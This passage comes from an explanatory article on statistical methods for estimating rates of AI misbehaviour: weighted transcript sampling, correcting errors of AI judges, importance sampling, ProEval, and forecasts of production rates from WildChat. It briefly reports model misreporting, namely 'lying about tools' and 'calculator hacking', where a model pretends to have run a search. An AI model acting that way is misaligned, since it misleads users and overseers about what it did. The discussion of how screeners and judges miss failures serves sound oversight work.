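The sum runs over the reviewed transcripts, and yᵢ is 1 if transcript i is anomalous and 0 if it isn't. An anomalous transcript adds 1/πᵢ to the sum with probability πᵢ and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds 1 on average. The average sum over repeated samples is therefore the true number of anomalous transcripts.

The screener doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, and it can look directly for the behaviour. But the evaluator has to set the inclusion probabilities before the review and draw the sample at random. If reviewers browse and read whatever looks interesting, those probabilities are unknown. The weights also can't correct for a definition of the behaviour that someone wrote to fit the cases they had just read.

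### An example with 100,000 transcripts

Suppose the screener flags 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts. Reviewers read all 1,000, plus 2,000 drawn at random from the other 99,000.

| Group | Transcripts | Reviewed | Confirmed | Weight | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Unflagged | 99,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 49.5 | 198 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,000 | 304 | | 498 |

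The estimated overall rate is 498 in 100,000, or 0.50%, compared with 30% among the flagged transcripts. Dividing the 304 confirmed cases by the 3,000 reviewed transcripts would give 10%, which isn't a useful rate because it would fall if the evaluator read more unflagged transcripts.

Reviewers read every flagged transcript, so all the sampling error comes from the unflagged group. The standard error of its estimated total is:

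99,000 × √(0.002 × 0.998/2,000 × (1 − 2,000/99,000)) ≈ 98 cases

The standard error of the overall rate is about 0.10 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 0.31% to 0.69%, but this is a poor approximation with only four cases. A Wilson interval for 4 in 2,000 gives between 77 and 508 anomalies among the unflagged transcripts, so the overall rate is between about 0.38% and 0.81%.

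### What is lost if nobody reads the unflagged transcripts

With only the flagged transcripts, the evaluator would know that at least 300 of the 100,000 are anomalous, but would have no upper limit. Every unflagged transcript would have an inclusion probability of zero, and weighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of review. The flagged transcripts would look the same whether the screener had missed ten anomalies or ten thousand.

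In the example, the screener caught about 60% of the anomalies (300 of an estimated 498). The evaluator can't assume this share will stay the same for the next model. If the next model misbehaves just as often but in ways the screener catches only 30% of the time, the number of confirmed cases will fall from about 300 to about 150. Without a sample of unflagged transcripts, the drop would look like a large improvement in safety.

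Sampling the unflagged group is useful even if reviewers find no anomalies. If they found none in 2,000 transcripts, the rule of three would put the rate in that group below 0.15%, which means fewer than about 150 missed cases. The overall rate would then be between 0.30% and 0.45%.

### Expressed distress in the Claude Opus 4 system card

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes a search for conversations in which the model seemed distressed or happy. Anthropic sampled 250,000 transcripts from early testing of an intermediate version with real users. It then used Clio, a privacy-preserving analysis tool, to screen the transcripts and group them by the apparent cause of the emotion.

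The screener flagged 1,382 conversations (0.55%) for any signs of distress and 1,787 (0.71%) for signs of extreme happiness or joy. The card gives the sizes of three example distress clusters as fractions of the conversations flagged for distress. Multiplying each fraction by 1,382 gives the number of conversations in that cluster.

| Apparent cause of distress | Share of distressed conversations | Transcripts | Share of all 250,000 |
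|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests for unethical content | 3.98% | 55 | 0.022% |
| Repeated failures at technical analysis | 3.33% | 46 | 0.018% |
| Uncertainty about its own identity and limits | 2.24% | 31 | 0.012% |

The card clearly labels the denominator, but a reader who missed the label would overestimate how common each cluster is by a factor of about 180. The 0.55% figure doesn't depend on which clusters turned out to be interesting, because Anthropic screened for distress in general and reported the total.

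However, 0.55% is the share of conversations the screener flagged, which may differ from the share in which the model expressed distress. The card's account of this analysis doesn't report how many of the 1,382 were false alarms, or any check of the other 248,618. If Anthropic had checked a random 2,000 of the unflagged conversations and found no distress, it could have concluded that the screener probably missed no more than about 370 conversations, or 0.15% of the total.

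### Judge errors when the behaviour is rare

A judge's sensitivity is the share of anomalous transcripts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean transcripts that it passes. If the true rate is θ, the apparent rate, following the formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), is:

apparent rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Suppose the true rate is 0.5% and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The judge will flag about 1.4% of transcripts, nearly three times the true rate, and about 69% of its flags will be wrong.

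Solving the formula for θ gives a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction recovers the 0.5% if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly. If the true specificity is 99%, an evaluator who estimates it at 99.5% gets a corrected rate of 1.1%, and one who estimates it at 98.5% gets a negative rate. Measuring a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 clean transcripts with human labels.

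*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows that the correction can be coarse. It tested a judge on 94 pairs of dissimilar review items, and the judge wrongly called three of them similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The paper therefore sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the apparent rate is below 3.2%. A judge checked this way can't distinguish a true rate of 0.5% from zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

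The correction fails if the judge flags nothing, because no formula can recover the true rate without flags to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check on a food-ordering agent that passed all 100 conversations in a batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The judge's notes often mentioned such problems, but nobody had connected its quality scores to the check.

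In the 100,000-transcript example, people confirmed every case, so the screener's mistakes don't bias the estimate, but the reviewers' mistakes do, especially in the unflagged group. If reviewers wrongly confirm one clean transcript in 1,000, they will add about two false cases to the sample of 2,000, which weighting will turn into about 99 in the estimate. A second reading of the four confirmed cases would take a few minutes and could remove such errors.

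### Sampling likely failures more often

The evaluator can get a more precise estimate from the same 2,000 reviews by sampling some unflagged transcripts at a higher rate than others. Suppose the screener gives each transcript a score, and 9,000 of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts fall just short of being flagged. If those 9,000 contain 180 of the 198 missed anomalies, reviewing 1,000 of them and 1,000 of the other 90,000 cuts the standard error from 98 cases to about 55. Each anomaly found counts as 9 cases in the first group and 90 in the second.

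Importance sampling gives each transcript its own chance of selection, based on its score. If the evaluator is 20 times as likely to draw a transcript as under uniform sampling, an anomaly in it counts one twentieth as much. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines this method with fixed groups. The resulting estimate is unbiased if every possible error has some chance of selection, the weighted results have finite variance, and the draws within each group are independent.

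The method was tested on classifiers, to estimate how often each mislabelled its inputs. On a set of handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, the estimate from 100 labels had a mean squared error about nine times lower than with random sampling. On a small breast cancer data set, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores were a poor guide to the errors, but adding groups made it better than random sampling. On another set of digits, adding groups reduced the benefit.

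The main danger is an anomaly that the screener scores as very unlikely to be anomalous. The evaluator will rarely draw it, and when they do, its large weight dominates the estimate. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but any one estimate may be far off.

The same problem arises when evaluators change the model to produce more failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples replies from a version of the model amplified to fail more often. In one illustrative batch, 124 of 1,024 replies were failures. Weighting each failure by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the amplified one, then averaging over all replies, gives an unbiased estimate of the original rate, as long as the amplified model can produce every failure that the original can. In a batch of practical size, though, the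 amplified model may not produce some of the original's failures. The paper therefore uses this estimate only as a cross-check on its main one, which assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with the amount of amplification.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and use its internal activity to judge which half-written replies are likely to end in the rare failure. They then devote more samples to continuing those replies.

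### ProEval

ProEval, from Google DeepMind, both searches for failures and estimates how common they are. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, base both tasks on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a score for every test question and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. To estimate a failure rate, ProEval works as follows:

1. It learns from earlier models' results which questions models tend to fail together.
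2. It runs the new model on the question that would most reduce the uncertainty about the average score.
3. It updates its predictions for all the questions.
4. When the budget runs out, it averages the predictions over the whole benchmark.

To find failures, ProEval instead picks questions that the new model will probably fail and whose results are still uncertain. It can also use a language model to write harder questions based on them. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no reasoning questions, 48% of the questions ProEval picked were failures, compared with 17% of randomly chosen ones. Much like the 30% among flagged transcripts, the 48% measures how well the search finds failures, so ProEval doesn't use it as the failure rate.

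Huang and colleagues tested the estimates on nine benchmarks. The table gives the error for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points, after they ran 1% of the questions.

| Benchmark | Random sampling | ProEval, with earlier results on the benchmark | ProEval, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 10.0 | 6.7 | 26.0 |
| DIVE | 10.8 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| GQA | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
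| Jigsaw | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 6.3 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| StrategyQA | 6.2 | 1.1 | 13.4 |
| SVAMP | 6.5 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| ToxicChat | 6.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

ProEval beat random sampling every time when it had earlier models' results on the same benchmark, but it did worse than random sampling on three benchmarks when it had only the wording of the questions. Four versions of importance sampling did worse than random sampling on both MMLU and Jigsaw, which suggests that 1% of a benchmark is too few questions for reweighting to work well.

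Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, but in a narrower sense than the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is. Their proof assumes that the earlier models' scores and the new model's scores are random draws from one shared Gaussian process, and that every earlier model answered the same questions. The estimate then equals, on average, what someone would calculate from the same answers if they knew that process exactly. It can still be wrong for a model that differs from its predecessors. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate doesn't need the models to be alike, because it relies only on the randomness of the evaluator's sampling.

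The difference matters most for new kinds of misbehaviour. In the version that uses earlier scores, ProEval learns only from questions on which those scores varied. If every earlier model passed a question, the formula predicts that the new model will pass it too, even after the new model has failed it. Suppose all the earlier models passed 900 of 1,000 questions, and a new fault makes the new model fail 90 of those 900. ProEval's estimate would leave out all 90 failures, making it 9 percentage points too low.

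ProEval partly guards against unsuitable comparisons by using only earlier models that performed similarly to the new one on other benchmarks, and it gives no estimate if there are fewer than three. Using unsuitable models increased the error by up to 100 times. But this safeguard can't detect a fault that appears only on the benchmark being estimated.

The proof also requires far more earlier models than tested questions. The experiments used 16 models and tested 7 to 20 questions per benchmark, so the evidence for ProEval's accuracy is the results in the table, not the proof. Huang and colleagues report that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer questions than other methods to get within 1 percentage point of the true rate. That level of accuracy is useful for ordinary benchmark scores, but for a behaviour with a rate of 0.50%, an error of 1 point is twice the rate.

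### WildChat and the choice of reference population

All these methods estimate a rate for the reference population, the set the evaluator sampled from. That rate predicts what users will encounter only if the set resembles real use.

Outside researchers can't see the private user conversations that developers hold, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People who agreed to share their chats got free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether this older data could predict how often OpenAI's newer models misbehave. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, replaced the last reply with one from each of five newer models, and had an AI judge look for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour. They then compared the resulting rates with those in OpenAI's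 production traffic, which is real use of its released models.

On average, the WildChat predictions were within roughly a factor of three of the production rates, which spanned four orders of magnitude across behaviours. Some predictions were much further off, but 95% were within a factor of about 11. For six agentic behaviours, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, in which a model has few opportunities to misbehave in these ways.

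More WildChat conversations would not improve the estimate much. If a behaviour appears in 30 of 100,000 conversations, the 95% interval for sampling error is 21 to 43. An error of a factor of three either way gives a range of 10 to 90, and most of that uncertainty comes from differences between WildChat users and current ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, repeated the comparison for three models using recent production conversations instead of WildChat, and the average error fell from a factor of 2.44 to 1.75.

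Williams and colleagues also tested a reference population made of flagged cases, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are production prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. The next table compares the rates of hateful content for these prompts and for production traffic, in cases per 100,000.

| Model | Challenging Prompts | Production traffic | Ratio | Forecast from earlier production conversations |
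|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15,900 | 38.0 | 418 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,100 | 17.8 | 118 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5,700 | 39.0 | 146 | 25.1 |

An evaluator can't estimate the production rate by dividing the Challenging Prompts rate by a fixed number, because the ratio between the two varies too much between models. A Horvitz–Thompson correction isn't possible either, because prompts that never caused trouble had no chance of being in the set. Across nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Forecasts from ordinary production conversations got the direction of the change right in 12 of those cases, while forecasts from Challenging Prompts got it right in seven.

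Recent production data still have gaps. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with GPT-5.2 predicted rates at least as well overall as the forecasts did. The largest forecast error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the production rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a better sample of conversations would not fix.

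They also left out business and API customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. All of these had an inclusion probability of zero, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining ChatGPT traffic.

Very rare failures need a different sampling plan. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this with weights, as in the estimates above. This method would still miss failures that arise only when a new model has abilities or tools that no earlier conversation required.
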